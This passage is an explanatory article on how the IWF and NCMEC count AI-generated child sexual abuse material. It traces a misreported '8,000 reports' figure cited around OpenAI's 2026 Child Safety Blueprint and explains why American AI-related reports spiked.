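# AI-generated child sexual abuse material: the report figures cited around OpenAI's 2026 Child Safety Blueprint

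## What is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and who counts it?

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is images, videos or other content showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. American statutes still use the term "child pornography", but many people who work on the problem avoid it because it implies a consent that no child can give, as Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with generative AI, which is software that produces pictures, video, sound or text on request. The child it depicts may be real or invented.

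Nobody has measured how much AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) exists. The best-known figures come from two organisations, each of which counts what it finds or receives. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British hotline that finds, assesses and removes CSAM online. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the American clearinghouse to which technology companies must report the CSAM they become aware of. On 8 April 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI*, a policy blueprint on child sexual exploitation involving generative AI. It makes recommendations on state law, companies' reports to NCMEC and safeguards inside AI systems. Press coverage of the blueprint also cited an IWF figure of more than 8,000 "reports".

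AI-generated child sexual abuse material includes wholly synthetic images of children who do not exist, ordinary photographs of real children that have been made sexual, and new images of known victims, whose past abuse was recorded and who are now shown in scenes that never took place. Photographs are often altered with "nudify" apps, which fake nudity. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* mentions cases across the United States in which the person responsible was often a classmate. Even wholly synthetic images can draw on the abuse of real children, because offenders often train models on images of real victims, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The IWF breaks its AI totals down by severity, sex and age, so they don't show how many of the items depict a real child.

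### Realistic images and "prohibited" ones

British law classifies AI images by how they look. Under *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, an image that would look like a photograph if printed is a "pseudo-photograph", however it was made. Prosecutors bring the same charges as for a picture from a camera, under the Protection of Children Act 1978 or the Criminal Justice Act 1988. For these purposes, a child is anyone under 18.

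Cartoons, drawings and computer graphics that do not look like photographs come under a different statute, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. That offence excludes photographs, pseudo-photographs, and tracings or other derivatives of them. AI images can be either pseudo-photographs or prohibited images. The College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* describes an investigation in which the suspect's images did not meet the pseudo-photograph standard because they looked like cartoons. Both categories are illegal, but the IWF keeps separate lists and tallies for them, and its headline AI figures cover the realistic images.

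Sentencing guidelines also divide realistic images into three criminal grades: Category A (the most severe), Category B and Category C (the least severe). Prohibited images are not graded on this scale.

American federal law uses a different definition. According to Grossman and colleagues, it covers imagery made with a real minor, computer-generated imagery that a viewer could not distinguish from a real minor, and imagery altered so that an identifiable minor appears in it. Drawings and cartoons fall mainly under a separate obscenity statute, and companies have no duty to report violations of it. An image can therefore be illegal in both countries but appear only in the British count.

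### How the IWF works

The IWF receives reports from the public, the police, technology companies and other hotlines. Under-18s can also send in sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove, and these reports may not involve a webpage. But the IWF's *Hotline assessment overview* attributes most of its work in 2024 (63%) to proactive searching by its own staff, so the IWF's totals depend partly on where those staff choose to look.

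The work then has two stages, which produce different numbers. In the first, an analyst opens each report and decides whether the content is criminal under UK law. The analyst makes one entry per webpage, however much it contains, recording the age of the youngest child visible and the most severe category visible. A page with one Category A image and ninety-nine Category C images is therefore recorded as Category A. The IWF's *Methodology and datasets* warns that the youngest child and the most severe category may come from different images.

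In the second stage, a separate team grades each image and video individually. For a single still image, they record the severity and the age and sex of every child in it. For videos, and for "grids" that combine many pictures in one file, they record the severity but no details of individual children, partly to limit what staff have to watch. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* lists 17 analysts for the first stage and 14 assessors for the second.

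The IWF traces the server that holds the material and tries to have it taken down. More than 99% of what it found in 2025 was hosted outside the UK, according to the IWF's *How we assess & remove content*, and when the server is in the United States, the IWF alerts NCMEC and the hosting company at the same time. The same material can therefore appear in both countries' statistics, so adding the two sets of figures together could count it twice.

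### How the CyberTipline works

NCMEC is a private non-profit funded mostly by the federal government. Since 1998 it has run the CyberTipline, which takes reports from the public and from online companies, or "providers", such as social networks, cloud storage services and AI companies. Providers file more than 99% of the reports.

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires a provider that obtains "actual knowledge" of apparent CSAM on its service to report it as soon as reasonably possible. Since 2024 the duty has also covered the online enticement and sex trafficking of children. A large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. Two other clauses affect the report figures as much. One says that providers don't have to search for anything, and the other leaves the contents of a report to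 the provider's "sole discretion".

US law deliberately does not require companies to search for this material. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution restricts government searches without a warrant. Grossman and colleagues explain that if Congress ordered companies to scan their users' files, courts could treat the companies as agents of the government and throw out the evidence. Because scanning is voluntary, a company's report count depends on how thoroughly it searches as well as on what its users do.

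NCMEC tries to locate the offender or the child in each report and makes the report available to police. It classes a report as a "referral" if the reporting company has supplied enough information for police to act on, and as "informational" if the details are too thin or the image is a viral one that many others have already reported. NCMEC staff also view and label some files. They do not open files that nobody at the company has viewed, because a federal appeals court has held that NCMEC is a government entity or agent (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024, *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*).

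NCMEC uses a broad label for AI, "generative AI nexus". NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* applies it to reports in which generative AI played some part in the exploitation, including abusive conversations with no image and existing CSAM that a company found in the data it had collected to train a model. A count of reports with an AI nexus therefore covers much more than AI-generated images. The count can also change after publication. NCMEC cautions that its data are "never fully fixed", since later analysis may reclassify a file as AI-generated.

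### Hash matching

Both organisations rely on hashes, which are short strings of letters and numbers that a program computes from a file. Identical files give identical hashes, so a company can check each upload against a list of hashes of known CSAM and find copies without anyone viewing the picture again. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 providers. The IWF maintains its own list.

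Exact hashes, the type just described, match only identical files. Perceptual hashes give similar values for similar-looking images, so they can still match after a change in resolution, for example. Both need an earlier entry to match, and a newly generated image has none until somebody finds it, judges it criminal and adds its hash to a list. Until then, a company depends on user complaints or on classifiers, programs that estimate from an image's content whether it is likely to be CSAM. Developers cannot simply collect examples to train such a program, because possessing them is a crime. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) describes the workaround, which is to combine classifiers trained lawfully on separate traits, such as age.

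The choice of hash also determines what counts as one item. The IWF gives a separate hash to any file that differs from another, however slightly. That rule works reasonably well for photographs but less well for software that can produce many near-identical pictures, and the IWF does see creators generating large sets that show the same child. By Grimm's figures, the average image or video sent to the CyberTipline in 2023 arrived 2.09 times when matched by exact hash and 3.10 times when matched by perceptual hash. On those ratios, the looser perceptual matching finds about a third fewer distinct items in the same set of files.

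### One offender, one report or hundreds

A hypothetical case shows how the counting units work. A man makes 200 realistic AI-generated images of one real girl, all of them criminal. He puts them on a single webpage and keeps copies in a storage account with an American provider.

Someone finds the page and reports it to the IWF. An analyst confirms that it is criminal, and it counts as one report and one webpage (the IWF uses "URL", meaning a web address). Assessors then grade the 200 pictures, and each counts as one item. If ten of them had looked like cartoons, the count would be 190 criminal items and ten prohibited ones. In the annual statistics, this case adds one to the number of reports containing AI-generated imagery and 200 to the number of images.

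The storage company is not required to check the account, but suppose it does. Hash matching finds nothing because the images are new. A classifier flags them, and once an employee confirms that they are child sexual abuse material, the company must report them by law. It may send one report with 200 files or 200 reports with one file each; the statute does not specify which. NCMEC labels the files, traces the account and refers the case to the police. Its count of reports for the year rises by one or by 200, and its count of AI-related reports rises only if the company or NCMEC staff recognise that AI was involved.

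Suppose the pictures then spread, and 300 strangers each upload a copy of one of them to an American service. By then the pictures' hashes are on a list, so the services detect the copies automatically and file 300 more reports.

| What happens | IWF count | CyberTipline count |
|---|---|---|
| One webpage; the provider bundles the files | 1 report, 200 items | 1 report, 200 files |
| A separate webpage for each image; the provider reports each file singly | Up to 200 reports, 200 items | 200 reports, 200 files |
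| One webpage and one bundled report, then 300 strangers upload one copy each | 1 report, 200 items | 301 reports, 500 files (200 distinct) |

Every row has one girl in it, and one man who made the images.

The number of items per report varies widely in practice. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives totals for 2025 that work out to about 16 criminal items per report. In the US, Google's *Transparency Report* notes that one CyberTipline report may contain several pieces of content and that the same piece may be counted more than once. For OpenAI, Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) gives 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025. Reports therefore grew 79-fold while content grew 23-fold, so quoting only the growth in reports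 would overstate the growth in content more than threefold. "Content" here can include a user's typed request as well as a picture.

Bundling, which combines related reports into one, can lower the total even when offenders' behavior hasn't changed. Barnhart, in *Using the NCMEC Hash Value List as Part of Your Digital Forensics Workflow*, links part of the fall in CyberTipline reports in 2024 to a change that combined multiple reports of the same viral image. OpenAI's blueprint recommends that providers bundle reports by user or incident.

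Victims are the hardest unit to count, and neither organisation counts them in its headline figures. The IWF records the children visible in each still image, but the girl in the invented case would appear in that dataset 200 times, and the IWF says its figures do not necessarily represent unique individuals. NCMEC reports more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM since 2023, a figure that leaves out children nobody has identified. Files can far outnumber children in older material, where imagery of one child has appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years. Grossman and colleagues found that many people who work in child protection were exasperated to see the 36 million CyberTipline reports of 2023 described as 36 million victims.

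## Where did the figure of 8,000 reports come from, and what does it count?

The figure comes from the IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), a statement published on 24 March, two weeks before OpenAI's blueprint. Over the whole of 2025, the IWF's analysts counted 8,029 realistic abuse images and videos made with AI, 14% more than in 2024. News coverage of the blueprint got the unit and period wrong, giving the figure as more than 8,000 "reports" in the first half of 2025, up 14%.

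### How the claim spread

eWeek's *OpenAI Launches 'Child Safety Blueprint' Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* (2026) carried the claim on 9 April, the day after the blueprint came out, and credited it to TechCrunch, a technology news site. On 13 April Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose byline names an AI model as the writer, also credited TechCrunch. It had "instances" where eWeek had "reports", which happens to be nearer the truth, since one image could fairly count as one instance. It kept the wrong period.

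The aggregator Particle.news loosened the wording further, writing in *OpenAI Publishes Child Safety Blueprint to Curb AI‑Driven Child Exploitation* that the IWF logged more than 8,000 reports "in early 2025" and that OpenAI released its blueprint "after" that. eWeek placed the number under the heading "Why now?". A reader of either article could easily conclude that OpenAI had cited the figure or acted because of it.

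Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint*, the announcement that went with it, contains an IWF figure. Journalists added the British figure as background. The only statistic the blueprint gives on the problem is that 45 American states have laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM. Both documents deal with American law and reporting, and the organisations OpenAI thanks for their feedback are NCMEC, the Attorney General Alliance and Thorn, a child-safety non-profit.

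### The unit: images and videos, not reports

The March statement's figure of 8,029 counts individual files, and one IWF report can contain many files. The statement gave no number of reports for AI-generated material. The figure excludes 82 "prohibited" items, such as cartoons.

The number of reports appeared a few weeks later in the annual report that The Independent covered in late April in *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*. According to the IWF, all 8,029 items came from 491 reports, up from 193 in 2024.

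A journalist writing on 8 April could have looked up a ten-month total, though not that full-year one. The IWF's *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (November 2025) gave 426 reports of AI-generated material for January to October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. The IWF therefore cannot have had 8,000 reports by the end of June.

The IWF's figures for 2024 are slightly inconsistent, though not enough to affect the argument here. The ten-month count of 199 reports is higher than the full-year count of 193, possibly because the annual figure covers only reports with realistic imagery.

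The 14% increase also refers to the number of files. The IWF gives a total of 15,036 AI-generated images and videos for 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the 8,029 from 2025 leaves 7,007 for 2024, so the increase was 14.6%, which the IWF seems to have rounded down. Over the same period, its count of reports rose by 154% and its count of videos rose more than 260-fold.

### The period: a full year, not six months

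The IWF's published figures for the first half of 2025 are far below the claimed 8,000 reports. The IWF's *IWF urges for 'loophole' to be closed in proposed EU laws* (2025), published on 11 July, states that analysts found AI-generated material on 210 webpages between 1 January and 30 June, up from 42 in the first half of 2024. They also found 1,286 AI-generated videos, up from two, and graded 1,006 of them (78%) as Category A. The statement describes the increase in webpages as a 400% rise in "confirmed reports", so it treats confirmed reports and webpages as the same thing.

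The Japan Times (2025) correctly reported the same half-year counts that July, about nine months before the blueprint came out.

The July statement gives no total for still images, but the video counts show that the IWF cannot have reached 8,000 by the end of June, even counting files instead of reports. It found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, 1,286 of them in the first half, which leaves 2,157 for July to December. Subtracting those from the year's 8,029 files leaves at most 5,872 from the first half. The real number is probably lower, because the IWF presumably found some still images after June as well.

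| Source | Period | What it counts | Number | Change on the same period a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press claim, April 2026 | January–June 2025 | "Reports" | More than 8,000 | Up 14% |
| IWF, March 2026 | All of 2025 | Realistic images and videos | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| IWF annual report | All of 2025 | Reports | 491 | Up 154%, from 193 |
| IWF, November 2025 | January–October 2025 | Reports | 426 | Up 114%, from 199 |
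| IWF, July 2025 | January–June 2025 | Webpages | 210 | Up 400%, from 42 |
| IWF, July 2025 | January–June 2025 | Videos | 1,286 | Up from 2 |

The 14% increase eWeek reports is odd because it compares six months of 2025 with "the previous year". If that means all of 2024, "14%" would be a misleading description, because the IWF's monthly rate would have more than doubled.

### How the two errors may have arisen

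The sentence that eWeek repeated most likely came from someone merging two IWF statements. Its two incorrect details, "confirmed reports" and the first six months of 2025, both appear in the July 2025 statement, while the 8,029 and the 14% appear in the March 2026 statement. This is an inference from the wording, but it explains both errors without assuming that anyone invented a number.

The word "report" makes the mistake easier because in IWF statements it can mean a tip sent to the hotline, a tip that an analyst has confirmed, or a publication. The March statement's second paragraph announces "a new report", meaning a publication about AI-generated material, and its third paragraph gives the figure of 8,029 files.

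Other writers paraphrased the same statement imprecisely before the blueprint existed. *Online AI-generated child sexual abuse material increased in 2025* (2026), by the British charity CARE, opens with "over 8,000 cases" and gives the correct figure of 8,029 images and videos a few lines later. "Cases" could mislead readers because it suggests police investigations or individual children, and the IWF counted neither.

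*'Infinite violations'* (Desmarais, 2026), a Euronews article, gave the correct unit and year on the day the IWF published. But it describes the files as coming "from user reports", although most of the IWF's work comes from its own searches. This affects how to interpret a trend in the numbers, because a rise in user reports would suggest that more people are encountering the material, while a rise in what analysts find would not necessarily suggest that.

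### What the error changes

The claim overstates the number of reports by a factor of about 16 even when compared with all of 2025 (8,029 against 491), and by a factor of about 38 when compared with the 210 webpages that the IWF found in the first half of the year. It is even more misleading to a reader who knows what the IWF means by a report, because at 2025's average of about 16 files per report, 8,000 reports would hold roughly 130,000 images and videos.

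It also makes AI look like a larger part of the IWF's work than it was. In 2025, the IWF confirmed that 311,610 reports of all kinds contained or led to child sexual abuse material. The 491 reports with realistic AI-generated imagery were about 0.16% of those. If there had been 8,029, they would have made up 2.6% of the year's total, and a larger share of the six-month total if they had all arrived in six months. American readers might also assume that the 8,000 "reports" are the same kind of count as the CyberTipline's totals.

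The claim does, however, understate the change from 2024 to 2025. The 14% rise in files combines a fall in still images with a steep rise in videos. Still images fell by about a third, from 6,994 to 4,586, while videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The IWF thinks that people making this material may have moved from still images to video as freely available video models improved, but this is based on what its analysts have noticed, not on systematic records.

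The total of 8,029 hides the size of that change because it counts each image or video once. A 30-minute AI-generated video, like one Desmarais mentions, counts the same as a single still picture.

The number of reports grew much faster than the number of files because the average report held fewer files, about 16 in 2025 compared with 36 in 2024. The 154% rise in reports is the better guide to growth in the number of places where the IWF found this material, while the 14% rise in files is the better guide to growth in the number of separate files it identified.

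The faster rates also need care because they start from low counts. The number of videos rose from two to 1,286, a 643-fold increase, but the count of 1,286 is more informative than the multiple because almost any number is large relative to two. Webpages rose 400%. If reports and webpages are interchangeable, as the July statement implies, the IWF found about 151 in the second half of 2024 and 281 in the second half of 2025, which is a rise of only 86%, though still fast. The IWF warns in its *Executive Summary of the IWF Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) against reading any of its findings as a measure of global prevalence.

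The sentence in the press would be accurate if it said that the IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, from 491 reports, compared with about 7,000 from 193 reports in 2024.

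## What do the IWF's counts show from 2023 to mid-2026?

The IWF found realistic AI-generated CSAM in 42 reports in 2023, 193 in 2024 and 491 in 2025, almost a twelvefold rise in two years. The number of files has changed much less steadily. The number of still images fell in 2025 while the number of videos multiplied. In the first half of 2026, still images rose again, to a higher monthly rate than in 2024 or 2025.

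| What the IWF counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI-generated imagery | 42 | 193 | 491 | – |
| Realistic AI-generated images and videos | – | 7,007 | 8,029 | – |
| Still images only | – | 6,994 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos only | 0 | 13 | 3,443 | – |

A dash means no comparable figure is available. The zero for videos in 2023 is based on the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, which reports that the hotline first encountered such videos in early 2024.

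### Two versions of 2024

The 2024 total of 7,007 files comes from subtracting the 2025 count from the IWF's total for the two years together. *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the page in the IWF's annual report for 2024, published a year earlier, gives a slightly higher count of 7,063 realistic images and videos. Using 7,063 barely changes the fall in still images, which becomes 35% instead of 34%. The IWF most likely also used this older figure to calculate its reported 14% growth in files, because the 2025 total is 13.7% above 7,063 but 14.6% above 7,007, which would round to 15%.

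The same page also has a wider count, which covers reports with AI-generated imagery of any illegal kind. In 2024 the IWF acted on 245 such reports, 193 with realistic images and another 52 with "prohibited" ones, such as cartoons. Those 245 reports held 7,644 files, of which 581 were prohibited. The 491 reports counted in 2025 are comparable with the 193, an increase of 154%. Comparing them with the 245 would wrongly suggest that reports had only doubled.

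The 380% increase that the IWF announced for 2024, from 51 reports to 245, also uses the wider count. For realistic imagery alone, the increase was 360%, from 42 to 193. heise's *Watchdog* (2025), a German news report, had "380 percent more AI-generated images" in its headline, but its text correctly described an increase in reports. The IWF's 2023 data has no total for images, so a percentage increase in images cannot be calculated from it.

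The wider count, which includes both realistic and prohibited items, grew only 6% in 2025, from 7,644 files to 8,111 (8,029 realistic and 82 prohibited), because prohibited items fell by 86%. Image tools may have become so good at realism that fewer people made cartoons with them, or analysts may have spent less time on sites that host cartoons; the totals are consistent with either explanation.

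The total of 245 also supports the idea that the IWF's ten-month count of 199 reports for 2024 included prohibited imagery, since that would leave 46 reports for November and December.

### How solid is the 2023 figure?

The IWF's page for the year before, also titled *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, lists 51 URLs with illegal AI-generated images, 42 of them realistic. The later figures count reports instead of URLs, but the two are nearly the same. According to the IWF's *Types of Reports*, 310,437 of the 311,610 reports it confirmed in 2025 were URLs. The figures also cover the same legal category, so 42, 193 and 491 belong in one series.

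The 2023 count of 42 is still a weak starting point. The IWF only began monitoring AI early that year, and its analysts saw their first examples that spring, when both the technology and the search for it were new. The count also leaves out images from a 2023 IWF study of a forum on the dark web, the part of the internet that people can reach only with special software. Some of the growth from 2023 to 2024 must come from analysts learning where to look.

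In 2023, analysts also tagged 228 URLs as containing some AI-generated content, but not AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Adding up every URL with an AI tag would give a misleading total of 279, more than five times the number that had illegal AI-generated images.

### The first half of 2026

Around the start of October 2026, the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first six months of the year than in all of 2025. *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz* (2026), a report by the Belgian broadcaster BRF Nachrichten, puts the six-month count at 6,310, 40% more than the 4,512 found in 2025.

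The annual report had given 4,586 still images for 2025, 74 more than 4,512. Using the annual report's figure, the increase is 38%. The reason for the difference is unclear. Leaving out "grids", files that combine several pictures, doesn't explain it, because the annual total included 180 of them and would be 4,406 without them. Both totals count realistic images that meet the legal definition, and the difference is too small to change the trend.

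The choice of comparison year matters much more. The 6,310 images are well above the total for 2025, which was a low year for still images, but about 10% below the 2024 total of 6,994.

Because the 2026 figures cover only six months, monthly averages give a fairer comparison. Each month, the IWF identified an average of about 583 AI-generated still images in 2024, 382 in 2025 and 1,052 in the first half of 2026. The latest rate is 2.8 times that of 2025 and 1.8 times that of 2024. Still images did reach a new high, but the 40% figure in the headlines understates the change in pace since 2025 and doesn't show the earlier fall.

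These figures came without a video count. Pandey (2026) notes in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that they cover only still images, but also reports that analysts found more "material" in six months than in all of 2025. That broader claim can be true only if videos are included. The 2025 total was 8,029 files, so the IWF would have had to find at least 1,720 videos by the end of June 2026 to exceed it. It found 2,157 videos in the second half of 2025, and at that pace the total for the first half of 2026 would be about 8,470 files. The broader claim is therefore likely, but the published image count doesn't establish it.

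### Did offenders move from still images to video?

The figures for 2025 fit the IWF's suggestion that new open-source video models drew people away from making still images. The number of videos rose by 3,430, while the number of still images fell by 2,408. Videos went from 0.2% of the AI-generated files in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Only 12% of the other criminal files the IWF assessed in 2025 were videos.

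The 2026 figure fits less well. If the same people had given up still images for the other format, the monthly rate of still images should have stayed low, but it nearly tripled. The move may have been temporary, or more people may have begun making both. It may also have been smaller than the 2025 figures implied, because the count of still images could have fallen for at least two other reasons.

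One possible reason for the fall in 2025 is that analysts failed to recognise some AI-generated images. In its report for 2024, the IWF said that analysts recorded an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata (the information stored with a file) suggested so. AI-generated images were also getting harder to identify by eye. The IWF writes that many used to look overly polished, but that by 2025 some were grainy and badly lit, like the ordinary photographs its analysts see every day. Unrecognised AI-generated images are counted as photographs, so better image models can lower the AI count. This probably reduced the 2025 figure, but it probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the count rose in 2026 even though image models had not got worse.

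Analysts may instead have spent more of 2025 on sites where people were sharing video. The change in the IWF's totals would then reflect a change in its own work rather than in what offenders make. The published data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The yearly file counts are closer to a measure of newly identified files than of the amount in circulation, so a fall in the count also doesn't mean that fewer AI-generated images were online. Once the IWF has assessed and hashed a file, it does not need to assess exact copies again. An image graded in 2024 that turned up on a dozen new pages in 2025 should therefore add nothing to the 2025 image count, although each page could add a report. This may partly explain why reports rose by 154% in a year when the count of still images fell.

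### Why the percentages differ so much

The IWF has published increases of 14%, 154%, 400% and 26,385% for roughly the same period. All four are correct. They differ partly because they count different things, but mainly because they start from very different numbers.

| Published increase | What grew | From | To | Increase if the earlier count had been ten higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Images and videos, 2024 to 2025 | 7,063 | 8,029 | 14% |
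| 154% | Reports, 2024 to 2025 | 193 | 491 | 142% |
| 400% | Webpages, first half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | 42 | 210 | 304% |
| 26,385% | Videos, 2024 to 2025 | 13 | 3,443 | 14,870% |

The last column shows how much each percentage depends on its starting count. It recalculates the percentages as if analysts had found ten more items in the earlier period, which could easily happen on a single webpage. The 14% figure would not change, but the increase in videos would drop by almost half, even with the same number of videos in 2025.

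For the same reason, a small correction to the number of videos has a large effect on the percentage increase. In January 2026, the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reported 3,440 videos for 2025, an increase of 26,362%. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports 3,443 videos and an increase of 26,385%. The three extra videos are less than 0.1% of the total, but they add 23 percentage points to the increase.

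A percentage increase this large is also hard to read. A 400% rise means five times as many, and a 26,385% rise means about 265 times as many.

The 400% and 154% figures measure nearly the same thing over different periods. The IWF found much more AI-generated material in the second half of 2024 than in the first, so a comparison with the first half alone starts from a lower baseline.

The growth in videos also slowed sharply once the numbers were no longer tiny. The IWF found two in the first half of 2024, 11 in the second half, 1,286 in the first half of 2025 and 2,157 in the second. Almost all of the 26,385% increase came from the jump in the first half of 2025. The count then rose 68% between the two halves of 2025, which is still fast and is probably a better guide to what came next.

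The IWF's annual count of reports with realistic AI-generated imagery shows a milder version of the same pattern. It rose by 151 in 2024 and by 298 in 2025, although the percentage increase fell from 360% to 154%.

### How much of the IWF's work involves AI?

AI-generated material is a small part of what the IWF confirms, though its share depends heavily on the unit.

| Unit | AI-generated share in 2024 | AI-generated share in 2025 |
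|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 of 291,273 (0.07%) | 491 of 311,610 (0.16%) |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 of 729,696 (1.0%) | 8,029 of 512,980 (1.6%) |
| Still images | – | 4,586 of 449,298 (1.0%) |
| Videos | – | 3,443 of 63,682 (5.4%) |

The 2024 totals come from the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2024*. The *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) revised the number of confirmed reports for 2025 from 312,030, which the IWF had announced in January, to 311,610. The percentage is 0.16% with either number.

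AI has made the most difference to video. About one in 18 of the criminal videos the IWF assessed in 2025 was AI-generated, compared with about one in 98 of the still images. In 2024, the IWF counted only 13 AI-generated videos.

The AI-generated share of files is about ten times the AI-generated share of reports because each AI-generated report adds about 16 newly counted files on average, compared with about 1.6 for all other confirmed reports. Hashing probably explains much of this difference, since it identifies duplicates so that each picture is counted only once. Photographs of real abuse circulate for years, and the same picture can appear on many pages, each counted as a separate report. AI-generated files are more often new. Many confirmed reports also involve pages that only link to or advertise CSAM, which add no files to the count.

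Neither share measures exactly how much of the abuse material online is AI-generated. The report share counts a page with one AI-generated image the same as a page with a thousand, and the file share doesn't account for how often people encounter each file. In 2025 the IWF also assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from the Child Abuse Image Database, where British police forces store what they seize. Many were not criminal. If the IWF's file totals include the ones that were, AI's share of what analysts found online differs from 1.6%.

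The AI-generated share of criminal images and videos rose from 1.0% to 1.6% mostly because the total fell by 30%, from 729,696 in 2024 to 512,980 in 2025. If the total had stayed at its 2024 level, the 2025 share would have been 1.1%. The two totals also may not cover exactly the same sources, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the change. The share of reports involving AI-generated material more than doubled while the total number of confirmed reports grew by 7%, so that increase does reflect a rise in AI-related reports.

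AI-generated material makes up 1% or 2% of what the hotline handles, a proportion the IWF itself describes as "comparatively small". The IWF argues that the problem is urgent because the amount of material is growing quickly and because of the harm it causes, and a small share is consistent with both. But a figure like 26,385% can easily give the false impression that most of what the hotline handles is now AI-generated.

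### What the search itself contributes

The IWF cautions that its count of AI-generated videos depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. heise likewise notes that higher numbers in the IWF's statistics in general may come from better detection and don't necessarily mean that people are producing more.

The IWF's overall figures offer a rough check on whether reports of AI-generated material rose only because the hotline was busier. The IWF assessed 451,210 reports in 2025, 6% more than in 2024, and the number it confirmed grew by 7%. An overall increase of that size can't account for a 154% rise in reports of AI-generated material.

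However, a change in the analysts' focus could account for a good part of the growth. The 491 reports of 2025 amount to about nine a week, from a team of 17 analysts that confirms nearly 6,000 reports a week. One analyst who took an interest in AI-generated material, or one newly discovered website with a few hundred pages, could noticeably change the annual figure. The growth probably does reflect more AI-generated material online, since the tools became much better and cheaper over the same period, but the exact rate is much less reliable than the direction.

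File counts have a different weakness, because one large page can change the trend. If analysts had found one more page in 2025 with 1,000 new AI-generated images, the increase in files would have been 28% instead of 14%. If they had missed one page of that size, files would have fallen slightly. In each case, the number of reports would have changed by one.

The latest figure has the same problem. BRF Nachrichten gives no number of reports for the 6,310 images from the first half of 2026, so they could come from hundreds of separate pages or from a few very large collections. A few large collections would be much weaker evidence that the material is spreading.

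## Why did American reports rise from 67,000 to 1.5 million in a year?

About three-quarters of the rise came from Amazon. The company was checking the data it had gathered to train AI models, and it reported every suspected match to NCMEC. It later withdrew 99.6% of those reports because the files were not child sexual abuse material. Reports from everyone else also rose, from roughly 36,000 in 2024 to about 400,000 in 2025, but many of those don't concern newly generated images either.

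The figures cover CyberTipline reports with a "generative AI nexus", which NCMEC has tracked since January 2023.

| Period | All reports with an AI nexus | From Amazon's AI account | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 | 0 | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 67,000 | 30,759 | About 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 485,000 | 380,000 | About 105,000 |
| All of 2025 | More than 1.5 million | 1,098,047 | About 400,000 |

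The last column is calculated by subtraction, which assumes that NCMEC counted every report from Amazon's AI account as AI-related. Amazon opened that account in 2024, so it can't have affected the 2023 figure. The account's 2024 total comes from *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, a January 2026 open letter by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn.

NCMEC has given two totals for the first half of 2025. It gave The New York Times a figure of 485,000 in July, but in September its *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) put the number at 440,419, up from 6,835 in the first half of 2024. The lower total is less than the companies' figures for Amazon (380,000) and OpenAI (75,000) combined, so some of those reports must have fallen outside NCMEC's September count. The 2024 half-year figure also means that about 60,000 of that year's 67,000 reports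 arrived in its second half, so the climb began earlier than the annual figures suggest.

### One checkbox, several meanings

The form that providers use to report to the CyberTipline has a single checkbox for AI, labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC's technical documentation defines it narrowly, as marking a file whose content the provider believes is AI-generated. Providers use it much more loosely. For a study published in May 2025, Pfefferkorn and a colleague, Shelby Grossman, interviewed AI companies, other providers and NCMEC. They found that a provider might also tick the box for an old photograph in training data, a typed request with no image, or an attempt to upload a known abuse image as part of a request.

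NCMEC can't tell these reports apart unless the provider adds an explanation in a free-text box. A company whose software files thousands of reports a day is unlikely to write many explanations.

### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

Companies train AI models on huge collections of images and text, much of it copied from the public web, which contains some CSAM. Amazon scans the data it collects and removes suspected CSAM before training. In 2024 it set up a separate CyberTipline account, Amazon AI Services, to report what the scans found. Amazon filed about 84 reports a day through the account that year, more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025, and about 3,900 a day in the second half.

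The scan looked for hash matches with known abuse images. Perceptual hashing needs a threshold for how similar two images must be to count as a match, and Amazon deliberately chose a loose one. This makes sense for cleaning training data, because discarding a harmless photograph matters very little compared with leaving in a photograph of abuse. The problem arose because Amazon sent the same matches to NCMEC, apparently without anyone looking at them first. The fines for failing to report also give a cautious company some reason to send doubtful matches.

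The number of files scanned also drove up the number of reports. Amazon says it scanned billions of files. If it scanned two billion, an error on one file in 1,800 would produce more than a million false matches, while real CSAM would have turned up about once in 460,000 files. Even a fairly accurate scan will produce mostly false alarms when the material it looks for is that rare.

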